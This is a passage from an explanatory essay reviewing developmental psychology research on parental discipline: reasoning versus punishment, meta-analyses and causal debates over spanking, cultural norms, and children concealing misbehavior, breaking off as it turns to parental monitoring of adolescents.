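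Her father then points out that her brother is crying because there are no biscuits left. Feeling sorry for her brother is empathy, which becomes guilt if she also realizes that she caused his disappointment. This guilt depends on her brother's feelings rather than her father's anger, so she could feel it even if her father never found out.

One such talk probably does little, but a child has many of them. Hoffman argues that over time she remembers that taking things upsets people but forgets when she heard it and who told her, so the thought seems to be her own. After a frightening scene, she mainly remembers the angry parent. In terms of the worked example, a successful explanation lowers the value of the forbidden act instead of raising the penalty.

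The theory works best for rules whose breach hurts someone. A father can't easily appeal to anyone's hurt feelings when his daughter takes a biscuit that nobody else wanted. The claim about memory is also hard to test, because researchers would have to track what children remember of hundreds of ordinary conversations. They have mostly studied instead whether children whose parents explain more behave better.

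### Families that explain more

Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein made an early comparison of this kind in 1967, with seventh-graders. They measured guilt by having the children finish stories about someone who had done wrong, and collected teachers' and classmates' opinions of each child. Among middle-class children, those whose mothers explained more and used force less did better on several of these measures. Love withdrawal made little consistent difference. But the pattern largely disappeared among working-class children, and fathers' discipline had few clear links with any of the measures. A theory about how children's minds work should presumably apply to working-class children too, unless something else in their lives matters more.

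Carolyn Zahn-Waxler and her colleagues (1979) studied much younger children. They trained 16 mothers to record what happened whenever their toddler caused or saw someone's distress, and followed them for nine months. Toddlers were more likely to comfort people and make amends if their mothers explained the harm with strong feeling. Calm explanations had no such link. This fits Hoffman's view that a child has to feel some emotion to take in an explanation, although the sample was tiny and the mothers were recording their own behavior.

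Julia Krevans and John Gibbs (1996) tested whether explanations work by building empathy. Among 78 sixth and seventh graders, those whose parents explained more were more empathic, and the more empathic children were kinder and more helpful. The link between explaining and kindness shrank when the researchers compared children who were equally empathic, as it should if explanations work by building empathy. But it would also shrink if empathic children drew more explanations from their parents, who have more reason to tell a child that she has hurt someone if she cares.

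In that study, expressions of disappointment, such as "I expected better of you", were more strongly linked to helpful behavior than any other kind of statement, including accounts of the victim's feelings. That doesn't fit Hoffman's theory so neatly. A child who hears that her mother is disappointed may think about the person she hurt, but she may also think about her standing with her mother, which is at risk only if her mother finds out.

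More recent studies have followed children over time. In *Caregivers' everyday moral reasoning predicts young children's aggressive, prosocial, and moral development* (Essler and Paulus, 2022), 220 German mothers of children aged 5 to 46 months reported on nine consecutive evenings how their child had misbehaved toward someone, how they had responded and how the child had reacted. Children whose mothers reasoned with them more were less aggressive five months later, and shared with and comforted others more. They had also been more likely to judge their own misdeeds negatively at the time, whereas reprimands and physical interventions tended to lead to distress and anger.

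Reasoning probably had little effect on the five-month-olds. Mothers also reported both the reasoning and the biting, so a mother who thinks of her family as gentle may report more of the first and less of the second.

A study summarized by UC Davis followed children from age 3 to age 10. Mothers who favored explanations when their children were 3 reported less physical discipline and fewer behavior problems at age five and a half. But the children's behavior problems also seemed to lead mothers to use physical discipline, and over the following years, more use of either kind of discipline was associated with less use of the other. Some of the apparent advantage of explaining therefore probably arises because well-behaved children give their parents less reason to use physical discipline.

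These studies measured guilt, kindness and aggression, and most of the evidence came from people who knew the child. Kindness is a reasonable sign that a child cares about others, and a child may find it harder to fake kindness for months than obedience for an hour. But none of the studies left a child alone with something forbidden, so they don't show whether children who heard more explanations also followed more rules when no one was watching.

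### A buzzer, with and without a reason

Ross Parke did leave children alone in his 1969 experiment, and he randomly chose which of them heard a reason. About 80 boys in first and second grade chose between toys, and a buzzer sounded when they chose certain ones. Parke varied four things. The buzzer was loud or fairly soft, and it came as the boy reached for the toy or after he had picked it up. The experimenter had earlier been warm or distant. Some boys heard only that they shouldn't touch some of the toys, while others also heard that those toys were fragile and might break.

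The experimenter then left each boy alone with the forbidden toys for 15 minutes while an observer watched secretly. Boys who had heard the reason touched the toys less, whatever else had happened to them. The reason also changed how much everything else mattered:

| What Parke varied | Boys who heard no reason | Boys who heard a reason |
|---|---|---|
| Loud or soft buzzer | The loud one worked better | Little difference |
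| Buzzer at the reach or afterwards | The early one worked better | Little difference |
| Warm or distant experimenter | The warm one worked better | Little difference |

A boy who knows only that touching a toy sets off a buzzer has only fear to stop him, and how afraid he is depends on how loud the buzzer was and when it sounded. If he also knows that the toy is fragile, he has a reason to leave it alone that doesn't depend on either. A parent who discovers hours later that a child has emptied the biscuit tin can still give the child this kind of reason.

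Restraint also held up better among the boys who had heard a reason. They stayed about as restrained as they were at the start, while the boys who hadn't heard one touched the toys more as the 15 minutes went on. Estes's theory would predict that increase in touching, but the reason the other boys had heard, that a toy was fragile, still applied without the buzzer.

The experiment is better evidence for explaining rules than for Hoffman's theory, though, because "It might break" has nothing to do with anyone's feelings. The reason may even have worked as a threat. Touching a sturdy toy leaves no trace, but breaking a fragile one does, so some boys may have held back because they thought they were more likely to get caught.

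Leon Kuczynski's 1983 experiment tests Hoffman's idea more directly. He gave nine- and ten-year-olds a dull job to do near some attractive toys and told them not to look at the toys. He gave some children no reason, told some how looking would be bad for them, and told others how it would be bad for the experimenter. When left alone, the children who had heard about the consequences for the experimenter followed the rule best. Hoffman would expect this difference. It is hard to explain by fear of discovery, because the children who had heard about consequences for themselves had more to fear.

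Parke's 1969 experiment had no group that heard a reason without a buzzer. In later work, he and his colleagues added such a group and found that a reason alone restrained children better than a buzzer alone, and that the two together worked best. They also found that four-year-olds responded better to hearing that a toy was fragile than to hearing that it belonged to another child, while older children responded well to both reasons.

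Unlike the family studies, these experiments can show cause and effect. But Parke's boys had just met the experimenter, the buzzer was a mild punishment, and the test came minutes after the training. Parke also used so many combinations of conditions that each had only about five boys. The experiments leave little doubt that giving children a reason can make them hold back for a quarter of an hour when they are alone in a room. There is much less evidence on whether it can do so for a month.

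### Hearing the message and accepting it

If a reason has to suit the child's age, no single way of explaining a rule will always work. Grusec and Goodnow built their model of discipline around this problem. They argued that psychologists had spent too much time ranking methods and too little asking how children interpret them. In their model, a child internalizes a parent's rule only if she perceives the parent's message accurately and then accepts it.

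A child can fail at the first step with any method. A three-year-old may not understand a long, calm lecture about fairness, and if her father slaps her, she can tell that he is angry but not necessarily why. If he smacks her for taking a biscuit just after she admits it, she may conclude that she was punished for telling him.

According to Grusec and Goodnow, a child is more likely to accept a parent's message if she thinks the parent's reaction was appropriate, if she has some motive to agree, such as affection or concern for the person she hurt, and if she feels the idea was partly her own. This last condition resembles Lepper's advice to use just enough pressure. A child who understands the message but rejects it is the most likely to hide what she does, because she knows exactly what her parents want and doesn't want it herself.

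A more forceful message can make a child more likely to take it in but less likely to accept it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a girl takes in a gentle explanation half the time and, when she does, accepts it 80% of the time. The explanation then works 40% of the time. If she takes in a furious order 90% of the time but then accepts it only 20% of the time, the order works 18% of the time. A firm explanation that she takes in 80% of the time and then accepts 70% of the time works 56% of the time. A more distractible child might take in the gentle explanation so rarely that it works less often than the furious order.

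There is some evidence that children's judgments of discipline matter. In a survey, 93 students between fifth and tenth grade considered explanations and expressions of disappointment more appropriate than other methods, and said they felt both more guilt and more positive emotion in response. *Children's perceptions of maternal hostility as a mediator* describes a study of 349 young people on the West Indian island of St. Kitts, in which physical discipline was related to poorer adjustment partly because it made them feel rejected.

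Parents may not know what their children think of their discipline. Davidov, Grusec and Wolfe (2012), in *Mothers' Knowledge of Their Children's Evaluations of Discipline*, asked 59 children aged 6 to 9 what they thought of reasoning, verbal power assertion and having a parent acknowledge their feelings, and asked their mothers to guess the answers. How well the mothers guessed depended partly on the method. A mother who misjudges her child's view may keep using an approach that the child no longer takes seriously.

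An explanation can also come across as emotional pressure. *From parental psychological control to hidden emotional pressure* criticizes a kind of guilt induction in which parents dwell on their own sacrifice or suffering to get their way, making the child responsible for their mood. *How parents leverage guilt and pride* cites a comparison by Fung and Lau in which European American and Hong Kong Chinese parents who used guilt had worse relationships with their children. The use of guilt was also associated with feeling rejected in both groups, though more strongly in the American families. "Your brother is sad because you ate his biscuit" and "after all I've done for you" both aim at guilt, but only the first tells the child what was wrong with eating the biscuit. A child who often hears the second might well hide her misdeeds to spare her mother's feelings.

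Because the model allows the outcome to depend on the parent, the child, the offense and the method, it can fit nearly any result after the fact. If reasoning fails, one can say that the child didn't understand or accept it. The model makes a prediction only if someone measures perception and acceptance separately, before observing the child's behavior.

### Firmness and coercion

Diana Baumrind, who studied parental authority for decades at the University of California, Berkeley, thought her colleagues had drawn the wrong lesson from results like Hoffman's. In *Differentiating between Confrontive and Coercive Kinds of Parental Power-Assertive Disciplinary Practices* (2012), she argues that power assertion does harm only when it is coercive. Coercive parents are arbitrary and domineering, and want to show who is in charge. Confrontive parents are just as demanding and forceful, but they give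 reasons, are open to negotiation and aim to change a particular behavior.

Many studies would count both confrontive and coercive discipline as power assertion. A confrontive father might tell his daughter that she can't have more biscuits before lunch because she won't eat her lunch, and that he'll put the tin away if she takes another. If she does, he puts it away, even if she screams. A coercive father might say "because I said so" and then call her greedy in front of her friends.

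This is a serious objection to much of the research. Kochanska's measure of mothers' use of power ranged from firm handling to threats and slaps, so its link with poorer conduct could come mostly from the harsher behavior. Parke's results also support Baumrind, since a buzzer with a reason worked better than either alone, and that combination is closer to her confrontive parent than to a parent who only explains.

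But it is hard to tell how much of the benefit comes from firmness, because Baumrind's definition of confrontive power already includes reasons and negotiation. If children of confrontive parents do better than children of coercive ones, the reasons might explain the whole difference, and the firmness might do nothing or even some harm. Testing this would require comparing confrontive parents with parents who reason just as much but don't insist. *The relations among parental power assertion, control, and structure*, Grolnick's (2012) reply to Baumrind, suggests that asking which parts of parenting meet children's psychological needs could clear up some of the confusion. It also objects to Baumrind's enthusiasm for external incentives.

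Confrontive power is also hard to measure. Parents who use it prefer to talk first and punish only if the child refuses to cooperate. A researcher who counts punishments may therefore class the same parents as permissive if their child is easygoing and strict if their child is defiant. This confuses the parents' style with the child's temperament, and comparisons between strict and lenient families will tend to make strictness look bad. According to Smetana (2017), it also "remains controversial" whether Baumrind's preferred style is best for children everywhere.

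### Reasons backed by consequences

Robert Larzelere, a psychologist at Oklahoma State University, has made the strongest case that toddlers need more than explanations. *Punishment Enhances Reasoning's Effectiveness as a Disciplinary Response to Toddlers* (Larzelere et al., 1998) followed 2- and 3-year-olds until age 4. Disruptive behavior rose most among children whose parents reasoned often but never backed it up with punishment, and fell most among those whose parents reasoned often and punished when necessary. This difference would be surprising if explanations were enough on their own.

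One possible reason is that occasional punishment teaches a toddler to pay attention to explanations. If "that hurts him" has sometimes come before a time-out, she may listen to it the next time, even when no time-out follows. Hoffman's first step also involves pressure, but Larzelere places it in earlier encounters instead of the present one. *Disciplining young children* (1995), a review for pediatricians, similarly found that in most circumstances explanations and instructions alone did little to change young children's problem behavior.

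Forty mothers of toddlers recorded in diaries what they did after each fight or act of disobedience, and researchers counted the waking hours until it happened again. The average gap between fights was 20.0 hours after punishment and reasoning together, 9.3 hours after punishment alone, and 8.8 hours after reasoning alone. Children who misbehaved more were punished more, but they got more of every other kind of response too, and those responses had an even stronger link with misbehavior. The correlation therefore doesn't show that punishment made behavior worse.

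The diaries record only the misbehavior that mothers noticed. A toddler who has learned to pinch her brother when her mother is in the next room would also produce a longer gap between entries. But two-year-olds aren't very good at hiding misbehavior, and a pinched sibling usually cries out, so concealment is unlikely to explain much of the difference. It would be a more serious problem in a repeat of the study with ten-year-olds.

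The advantage of punishment also depends on when one measures the results. Medical Xpress (2015) reports a talk in which Larzelere described interviews with 102 mothers about five occasions when they had disciplined their toddlers. Offering a compromise worked best at the time for every kind of misbehavior. For whining and negotiating, reasoning came next. For hitting and defiance, time-outs and taking things away worked better than reasoning. Two months later, though, the defiant toddlers had improved most if their mothers had often reasoned with them, and had become worse if their mothers had offered too many compromises. Occasional punishment also helped these toddlers, provided their mothers used it less than about a sixth of the time.

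A mother who judged by same-day results would therefore have given up on reasoning with a defiant toddler, even though reasoning seemed to help most later on. She would also have kept offering compromises that made things worse. Parents presumably often choose their methods this way, because they see at once whether the hitting stops but can't easily tell what caused an improvement two months later.

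However, all of this evidence is correlational. A parent who reasons constantly and never punishes may differ from other parents in many ways, such as giving in more often or being exhausted. The mothers interviewed were also mostly married and well educated, and they reported both their own discipline and its results.

Randomized experiments could settle this question but have barely tested it. The 19 that Leijten and colleagues combined include enough tests of time-out, ignoring, praise and reprimands to analyze, but not enough of reasoning. Reprimands, which they define as telling the child what she did wrong, come closest to reasoning. In only three studies, reprimands raised compliance by about 0.7 standard deviations when they pooled observers' and parents' reports, less than half as much as time-out. None of the 19 experiments measured children's behavior beyond several weeks, which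 is too soon to see whether a child remembers the reason after forgetting who gave it.

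## Does corporal punishment cause worse behavior, or follow from it?

Researchers can randomly assign parents to use time-out or to ignore misbehavior, but not to hit their children, so nearly all the evidence on corporal punishment comes from comparing families that chose for themselves how much to use it. Children whose parents hit them more tend to behave worse, and psychologists have argued for more than twenty years about why.

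Corporal punishment is physical force meant to correct a child by causing pain but not injury. Spanking, usually an open-handed smack on the bottom, is the most common form. *The Strength of the Causal Evidence Against Physical Punishment of Children* (Gershoff, Goodman and colleagues, 2018) reports that over 80% of American parents still spanked their children in the 2010s.

### The size of the association

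The modern argument began with Gershoff (2002), *Corporal Punishment by Parents and Associated Child Behaviors and Experiences*, a meta-analysis that averaged the results of 88 studies of 36,309 people in total. It left out studies that had mixed corporal punishment with abuse. The table gives the average effect size, *d*, for each of the 11 outcomes.

| Outcome | Studies | People | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|
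| Immediate compliance | 5 | 170 | 1.13 |
| Moral internalization | 15 | 2,285 | −0.33 |
| Aggression in childhood | 27 | 12,326 | 0.36 |
| Delinquent and antisocial behavior in childhood | 13 | 7,016 | 0.42 |
| Quality of the relationship with the parent | 13 | 2,216 | −0.58 |
| Mental health in childhood | 12 | 4,884 | −0.49 |
| Physical abuse by the parent | 10 | 2,349 | 0.69 |
| Aggression in adulthood | 4 | 2,402 | 0.57 |
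| Criminal and antisocial behavior in adulthood | 5 | 1,248 | 0.42 |
| Mental health in adulthood | 8 | 5,851 | −0.09 |
| Abuse of own child or spouse | 5 | 7,019 | 0.13 |

This kind of effect size is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Suppose unspanked children average 50 on a scale of behavior problems, with a standard deviation of 10. With a *d* of 0.33, spanked children average 53.3. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63% of spanked children have more problems than the average unspanked child, compared with 50% if there were no difference. If 20% of unspanked children have serious problems, about 30% of spanked children do.

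The same result can also look tiny. A *d* of 0.33 equals a correlation of about .16, and squaring that shows that less than 3% of the variation in behavior goes along with spanking. Opponents of spanking tend to describe its effects in the first way and defenders in the second, so they can seem to disagree about the numbers when they don't.

Corporal punishment looked good on only one of the 11 outcomes, immediate compliance. A child who has just been smacked often stops, but she may not have internalized the rule. Gershoff counted children as having internalized rules if they obeyed in the longer term, felt guilty after misbehaving or made amends. Thirteen of the 15 studies found less internalization among children who received more corporal punishment. One of the two exceptions came from diaries that toddlers' mothers kept for Larzelere.

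The contrast fits the idea that punishment makes children obey only while the parent is there, but the compliance figure is unreliable. It comes from five studies with 170 people in total, 80 of them teenage boys in a single experiment, and the studies' results ranged from −0.25 to 3.39.

Gershoff's comparison also doesn't match the choice parents face. A father whose daughter has just hit her brother is choosing between spanking her and doing something else, such as sending her to her room, not between spanking her and having a daughter who never hits. In 2005, Larzelere and Brett Kuhn therefore compared physical punishment with other kinds of discipline in 26 studies that had measured both.

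Results varied with how parents used corporal punishment, as Larzelere, Cox and Smith (2010) recount in *Do nonphysical punishments reduce antisocial behavior more than spanking?* Severe physical punishment, or relying on physical punishment as the main method of discipline, had worse results than the alternatives, while ordinary spanking had about the same results. Spanking as a back-up, when a young child defied a milder measure such as time-out, reduced defiance or antisocial behavior more than 10 of 13 alternatives and about as much as the other three. The strongest evidence for the back-up result comes from four small trials of ways to enforce time-out.

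Many of the studies Gershoff combined measured spanking and behavior at the same time or asked adults to remember their childhoods. A third meta-analysis, *Spanking, corporal punishment and negative long-term outcomes* (Ferguson, 2013), used only the 45 available studies that followed children over time. Spanking had a correlation of .14 with later externalizing problems, which include aggression, defiance and rule-breaking. The average correlation was .07 in the eight studies that controlled for children's initial behavior. A correlation of .07 would mean that if 20% of unspanked children have serious problems, about 24% of spanked children do.

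Ferguson called correlations this small trivial. They may be trivial for one family, but in a country where most parents spank, an extra four children in every hundred would be many children. The adjusted correlation for children under 7 could also have been due to chance, while for those aged 7 to 11 it was .12.

Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor (2016), in *Spanking and Child Outcomes*, counted only spanking, because critics had said that harsher kinds of hitting inflated the earlier results. Across 75 studies of 160,927 children, the average *d* was 0.33. Spanking had a statistically significant association with worse results on 13 of the 17 outcomes. In seven studies that measured both spanking and physical abuse, the association was about two-thirds as strong for spanking as for abuse.

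Spanking no longer appeared to improve immediate compliance once Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor accounted for how obedient the children had been beforehand. *Risks of harm from spanking confirmed by researchers* (University of Texas at Austin, 2016) quotes Gershoff's conclusion that spanking was not associated with better immediate or long-term compliance.

*Physical punishment and child outcomes* (2021), a Lancet review by Anja Heilmann and colleagues, covered 69 studies that followed children over time. It found that physical punishment consistently predicted growing behavior problems and never predicted improvement, though it didn't calculate an average effect. In 2025, Jorge Cuartas and colleagues published a meta-analysis of research from 92 low- and middle-income countries. According to ScienceBlog's *Global Study Reveals Physical Punishment Harms Children’s Development Worldwide*, it included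 195 studies and linked physical punishment to worse results on 16 of 19 outcomes and better results on none. *Physical punishment of children* (2026), an article in the BMJ, puts the number of studies at 189.

There is little doubt that corporal punishment is associated with worse behavior. More studies of the same kind would make the estimate of the average association more precise, but they wouldn't show what causes it.

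### Did the misbehavior come first?

Parents, like the mothers in Kochanska's studies, may use more force because a child is difficult. If she is still difficult two years later, spanking will seem to predict her behavior even if it had no effect on it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect produces the supposed cause. The association could also come from confounding. A father who has lost his job may hit his children more and also quarrel with their mother in front of them, and the quarrels may be what upsets them.

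Larzelere and colleagues compare spanking with hospitalization. Older Americans who are hospitalized are about 30 times more likely to die than others their age, mainly because serious illness is what puts people in hospital. Measuring the treatment before the outcome doesn't remove this problem, because the illness came before both.

The usual remedy is to compare children who behaved equally badly at the start. But researchers can only match them on a rough measure of behavior, such as a mother's answers to six questions. Suppose they sort children into low, medium and high groups. One child in the high group might hit someone every day and another once a fortnight. The first child's parents will probably spank more, and she will probably still be the more aggressive child later. Spanking will then seem to do harm even within the group, a bias statisticians call residual confounding.

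Adjusting for earlier behavior can also remove part of the effect of punishment. If a father began spanking his daughter when she was 2 and this had made her more aggressive by 6, a study that starts at 6 will count that aggression as her baseline and measure only the harm done afterward. Most parents who spank do so mainly in the preschool years, so a study of schoolchildren may miss much of the harm.

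Another method is to measure how much each child's behavior changes, without matching the children first. This tends to make any kind of discipline look better, because parents step in when a child is behaving her worst, and she is likely to improve somewhat anyway.

Larzelere and colleagues tested how much these problems matter. They returned to American survey data that Murray Straus and colleagues had used in 1997 for what was then the strongest causal evidence against ordinary spanking. The sample was 785 children aged 6 to 9. In 1988, their mothers said how often they had spanked them in the past week, and in 1990 they rated the children's antisocial behavior. The mothers had also said how often they had grounded the child, taken away privileges or sent her to her room, and whether she had seen a therapist or counselor in the past year. Larzelere and colleagues ran the same analysis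 on each of these. Positive numbers in the table mean that the children behaved worse later:

| How the analysis handled behavior in 1988 | Spanking | Grounding | Removing privileges | Sending to room | Therapy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored it | .27 | .25 | .14 | .13 | .12 |
| Sorted children into three groups | .10 | .12 | .10 | .09 | .24 |
| Used a full score from 16 questions | .09 | .10 | .07 | .07 | .19 |
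| Corrected that score for measurement error | .04 | .04 | .04 | −.03 | .02 |
| Looked at change in the corrected score | −.04 | −.07 | −.04 | −.05 | .01 |

When earlier behavior was measured with three rough groups, as in the original study, spanking and grounding both seemed to make children worse, and therapy seemed more harmful than either. Therapy probably wasn't making these children antisocial. As the measure of earlier behavior improved, the apparent harm shrank for everything, and no result in the last three rows was statistically significant.

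This is good evidence that the original method could not be used to distinguish a harmful punishment from an ordinary response to a difficult child, but not that spanking is harmless. The mothers reported on a single week, which is a poor measure of how often they had spanked over the previous six or more years. Only 34 children had seen a therapist. When Larzelere and colleagues put all the measures into one analysis, spanking and grounding still predicted worse behavior in most versions, while removing privileges and sending children to their rooms did not. They argue that parents reserve spanking and grounding for worse offenses, which is plausible, but the two harsher-looking punishments could also have done some harm. The difference disappeared only when the researchers corrected for measurement error.

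Larzelere, Ferguson and two others later applied both kinds of adjustment to 47 studies. PsyPost's *Does spanking harm child development?* reports that adjusting for earlier behavior made spanking look slightly harmful, with spanking explaining 0.64% of the variation in externalizing problems. Looking only at changes in behavior made it look slightly helpful, explaining under 0.1%. If the first method is biased against spanking and the second in its favor, the true effect should lie between them, close to zero. But both methods miss any harm spanking did before a study began, so the true effect could lie outside that range.

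### Other ways to separate cause from effect

Gershoff and colleagues reply that studies using several stronger methods also link physical punishment to worse behavior. Cross-lagged studies measure both punishment and behavior repeatedly to test whether each predicts the other later. Four such studies, covering different ages from 1 to 16, found that physical punishment predicted worse behavior even after accounting for the effect of behavior on punishment. One followed 11,044 children between ages 5 and 8. Children's behavior problems also led to more physical punishment, so each seems to increase the other.

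If spanking had no effect, it would predict no change in behavior in these studies with a perfect adjustment, and slightly worse behavior with an imperfect one. Most of the studies found roughly the latter. Gershoff and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they add that spanking should have predicted improvement if difficult children explained the whole association.

Fixed-effects studies avoid part of the problem by comparing a child with herself at different times. Anything about her or her family that stays the same, such as her genes or a lifelong hot temper, can't explain why she behaves worse in one year than in another. Andrew Grogan-Kaylor applied this method to data from the same survey Larzelere used. Children's behavior problems rose when their parents went from no spanking in the past week to one, and going from one to several predicted a similar rise. But the method doesn't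 rule out other causes that change over time. A girl who hates her new school, for example, may behave worse and get spanked more in the same year.

In matching studies, researchers pair spanked children with unspanked children who are similar in other ways. Gershoff and two colleagues matched about 12,000 American children on 38 characteristics, including family income, the parents' mental health and teachers' ratings of the children's behavior. One and two years later, teachers rated the spanked children as having more externalizing problems, though no more anxiety or sadness. A Japanese study that matched more than 29,000 children on 28 characteristics also found more behavior problems among spanked children.

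The teachers' ratings are an advantage over having mothers report both the spanking and the behavior, because a teacher usually doesn't know what happens at home. But matching can only account for what the researchers measured, and a child who behaves well for her teacher may behave badly at home.

To help separate out the influence of genes, Sara Jaffee and colleagues studied 1,116 pairs of British twins in 2004. Identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much their parents smacked them, which suggests that parents were partly reacting to the children's inherited temperaments. Largely the same genes seemed to affect how antisocial the children were. Physical abuse, however, depended far more on the family than on the child.

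Stacy Lynch and colleagues (2006) studied 887 pairs of Australian adult twins and their children. Identical twins have the same genes to pass on, so if one hits her children and her sister doesn't, the difference between the cousins can't come from a genetic difference between the sisters. Even in this comparison, the children of parents who used harsh physical punishment had more problems. Milder corporal punishment by itself had no significant association with the children's problems.

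These two studies suggest that much of the association with ordinary smacking reflects the child or the family, while harsh punishment probably does harm of its own. A study of American twins by Alexandra Burt and colleagues (2021) found that even within identical pairs, the twin their parents treated more harshly tended to be more antisocial. Identical twins have the same genes, so genes can't explain that difference, but parents may be harsher to whichever twin has been behaving worse.

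Some randomized trials have also tried to reduce spanking. In one, parents whose children were randomly given a place in Head Start, an American preschool program for poor families, cut down on spanking more than other parents did, and children whose parents cut down more were later less aggressive. Gershoff and colleagues take this as evidence that spanking had been causing some of the aggression. But the trial randomized the whole program rather than spanking alone, so the lower aggression may have come partly or wholly from preschool itself or from parents becoming calmer in other ways.

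These studies make it unlikely that spanking improves behavior in the long term, since none of the better methods shows a clear improvement. They also suggest that part of the simple association between spanking and worse behavior comes from parents reacting to difficult children. It is uncertain whether occasional mild spanking does any harm, because the estimated effects are small enough that imperfect adjustment could explain them.

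### Four trials of time-out

The only randomized trials of spanking itself come from the 1980s and 1990. Mark Roberts and his colleagues were teaching mothers of defiant children aged 2 to 6 to use time-out. Time-out fails if the child gets off the chair early, so they compared ways of responding when that happened. Depending on the group, the mother would spank the child, hold them in the chair, shut them briefly in a room behind a plywood barrier, or let them go.

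In a 1981 trial, spanked children obeyed far more than children in the other conditions (*d* = 3.39). But Leslie Atkinson and colleagues point out in a reanalysis that the spanked children also spent much longer in time-out, which may explain the difference (described in Dolan, 2026, *Researchers find major flaws in the historical clinical trials*).

Later trials compared spanking with other ways of enforcing time-out. Dan Day and Roberts (1983) assigned 16 children to either spanking or the barrier, and the two groups obeyed their mothers equally well afterwards (*d* = −0.01). Roberts and Scott Powers (1990) assigned nine children each to spanking, holding, the barrier and letting the child go. The spanked children obeyed slightly less than the other three groups combined (*d* = −0.25). But with only eight or nine children in a group, a trial would miss a difference as large as one standard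 deviation more often than not.

Psychologists still disagree about how to interpret these four trials. Larzelere's group concludes that spanking worked significantly better than letting children leave. Gershoff and colleagues say the groups differed in obedience before the trials began, and that spanking's advantage disappears if one compares how much each group improved. Atkinson and colleagues think comparing improvement exaggerates the benefits of spanking and is the wrong way to analyze randomized experiments. They compared the groups' final behavior instead, using all 68 pairs of mothers and children, and also found no significant advantage for spanking.

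Critics of the trials therefore reach the same conclusion by opposite methods, which suggests that the data can settle little. But Larzelere and Atkinson agree that shutting the child in a room worked about as well as spanking. A parent who needs a back-up for time-out therefore has an alternative to hitting, although Roberts's team wondered whether rooms in ordinary homes would be as suitable as theirs.

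The trials provide very little evidence about whether children learn to stop or to hide. Mothers told the children to do things, such as pick up a toy, but never to leave something alone. In the families Kochanska studied, children who tidied willingly were hardly more likely than others to leave the forbidden shelf alone. The mothers in the trials were also there to enforce their instructions, so a child who had learned to obey only when her mother was present would have counted as a success.

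### Where most parents do it

A child might not take spanking as a sign of rejection in a place where every parent spanks. Psychologists call this the cultural normativeness hypothesis. It predicts that physical punishment does less harm, or even some good, where people consider it normal.

Jennifer Lansford and colleagues (2005) studied 336 mothers and their children in China, India, Italy, Kenya, the Philippines and Thailand. They asked how often the mothers used physical discipline, how common the families thought it was, and how aggressive and anxious the children were. Physical discipline was less strongly associated with aggression and anxiety where people thought it was more common. But even in those places, children who received more of it were more aggressive and anxious.

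American studies have mostly used race as a stand-in for culture, because Black parents approve of spanking more, on average, than White parents. Some early studies found that spanking predicted more behavior problems among White children but not among Black children. *Race as a Moderator of Associations Between Spanking and Child Outcomes* (Gershoff and Grogan-Kaylor, 2016) combined five studies that reported results separately for Black and White children. The effect sizes were almost identical, at 0.27 for 11,814 White children and 0.28 for 3,065 Black children. But race is a crude measure of what a child thinks is normal, because discipline varies widely among both Black and White families.

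The meta-analysis by Cuartas and colleagues found harmful associations in many countries where physical punishment is widespread. This seems to count against the hypothesis as well, but it rules out only the stronger claim that children there generally benefit. The hypothesis can also mean that the harm is merely smaller there, which is compatible with a harmful association everywhere. Wiggers and Paas (2022), in *Harsh Physical Discipline and Externalizing Behaviors in Children*, reviewed 22 articles and still counted cultural normativeness among the factors that affect the strength of the association.

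A child may also know that a punishment is normal and still feel hurt by it. Gershoff notes that in the study of young people on St. Kitts, accepting harsh physical punishment as right did not protect them from its apparent effects.

The same problems of cause and effect apply here. If most parents in a town spank for small offenses, you can't infer much about whether a child is difficult from whether they are spanked. In a town where spanking is rare, the parents who do it may have unusually difficult children or unusual problems of their own. The association between spanking and bad behavior would then be weaker in the first town, even if spanking had the same effect on children in both.

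### Misbehavior that nobody reports

A parent who spanks a girl for running into the street wants her to learn that traffic is dangerous, but Gershoff points out that the girl may instead learn not to run into the street when that parent is around. Several psychologists have suggested that corporal punishment teaches children the value of not getting caught. The meta-analyses provide little direct evidence on this, because most of their studies record behavior that someone noticed.

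Larzelere's outcome measure, for example, was the mother's answers to six questions, including whether the child "cheats or tells lies". A mother can report only the lies she recognizes. If spanking led a child to lie more often but more skillfully, so that the mother noticed fewer lies, the child's score would improve. Other measures have different gaps. Classmates may see what a teacher misses, and criminal records include only offenses the police learned about.

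Concealment would usually make spanking look better than it is, much as the moderate penalty in the worked example reduced how often the parent caught the child but not how often the child misbehaved. Most studies find more reported misbehavior among spanked children, so hiding can't explain the association. But it might mask some of the harm, and it makes a finding of no effect harder to trust. If mothers report as much misbehavior in spanked children as in others, but spanked children hide more of it, then spanked children actually misbehave more often.

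This depends on spanked children hiding more, which the meta-analyses can't establish. The West African comparison gives some reason to expect it, because pupils at the school that beat children lied more often and more skillfully about the toy. Larger studies of corporal punishment in schools have mostly measured other outcomes. Visser, van der Put and Assink (2022), in *The Association between School Corporal Punishment and Child Developmental Outcomes*, found a correlation of .27 with externalizing behavior across 21 studies, but pupils who fear being beaten have as much reason to hide misbehavior from their teachers as from anyone else.

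Young people can report some of the misbehavior that adults miss. In one study that Gershoff included, about 330 young teenagers reported their own truancy, drinking, stealing and drug selling. These behaviors had almost no association with their parents' use of corporal punishment (*d* = 0.05). But teenagers who hide things from their parents may also hide them from a researcher, even one who promises confidentiality.

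A few of the studies did leave people alone with a chance to cheat. In 1961, Roger Burton and colleagues left four-year-olds alone with a game and watched whether they kept its rules. Gershoff calculated a *d* of −0.62 for the 76 children, meaning that those who received corporal punishment were more likely to break the rules. In 1938, Donald MacKinnon left 93 young men alone with difficult problems and an answer book that they were allowed to use only in part. The *d* for that study was −0.30, based on what the men remembered of their childhoods. Robert Grinder's 1962 study of 140 sixth-graders, who could win a prize by falsifying their scores, found a slight association in the opposite direction, with a *d* of 0.15.

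Weighted by sample size, these three results average about −0.17, which is half the overall figure for moral internalization and small enough to be due to chance. In her commentary *To spank or not to spank*, Gershoff writes that spanking did not increase compliance when parents were absent. The three studies are consistent with that, but they included only about 300 people, and none controlled for how honest the participants were before they were first hit.

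## Do parents know what adolescents do by watching or by being told?

Parents can catch most of a toddler's misbehavior by staying in the room. They see far less of what a 14-year-old does, because she spends many evenings and weekends with her friends, and they can punish her only for what they find out. Psychologists used to advise parents of teenagers to watch them more closely, because teenagers whose parents did so seemed to get into less trouble. Around 2000, Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr, two researchers in Sweden, argued that most of the evidence for this advice had not measured how closely parents watched.

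### What researchers had been measuring

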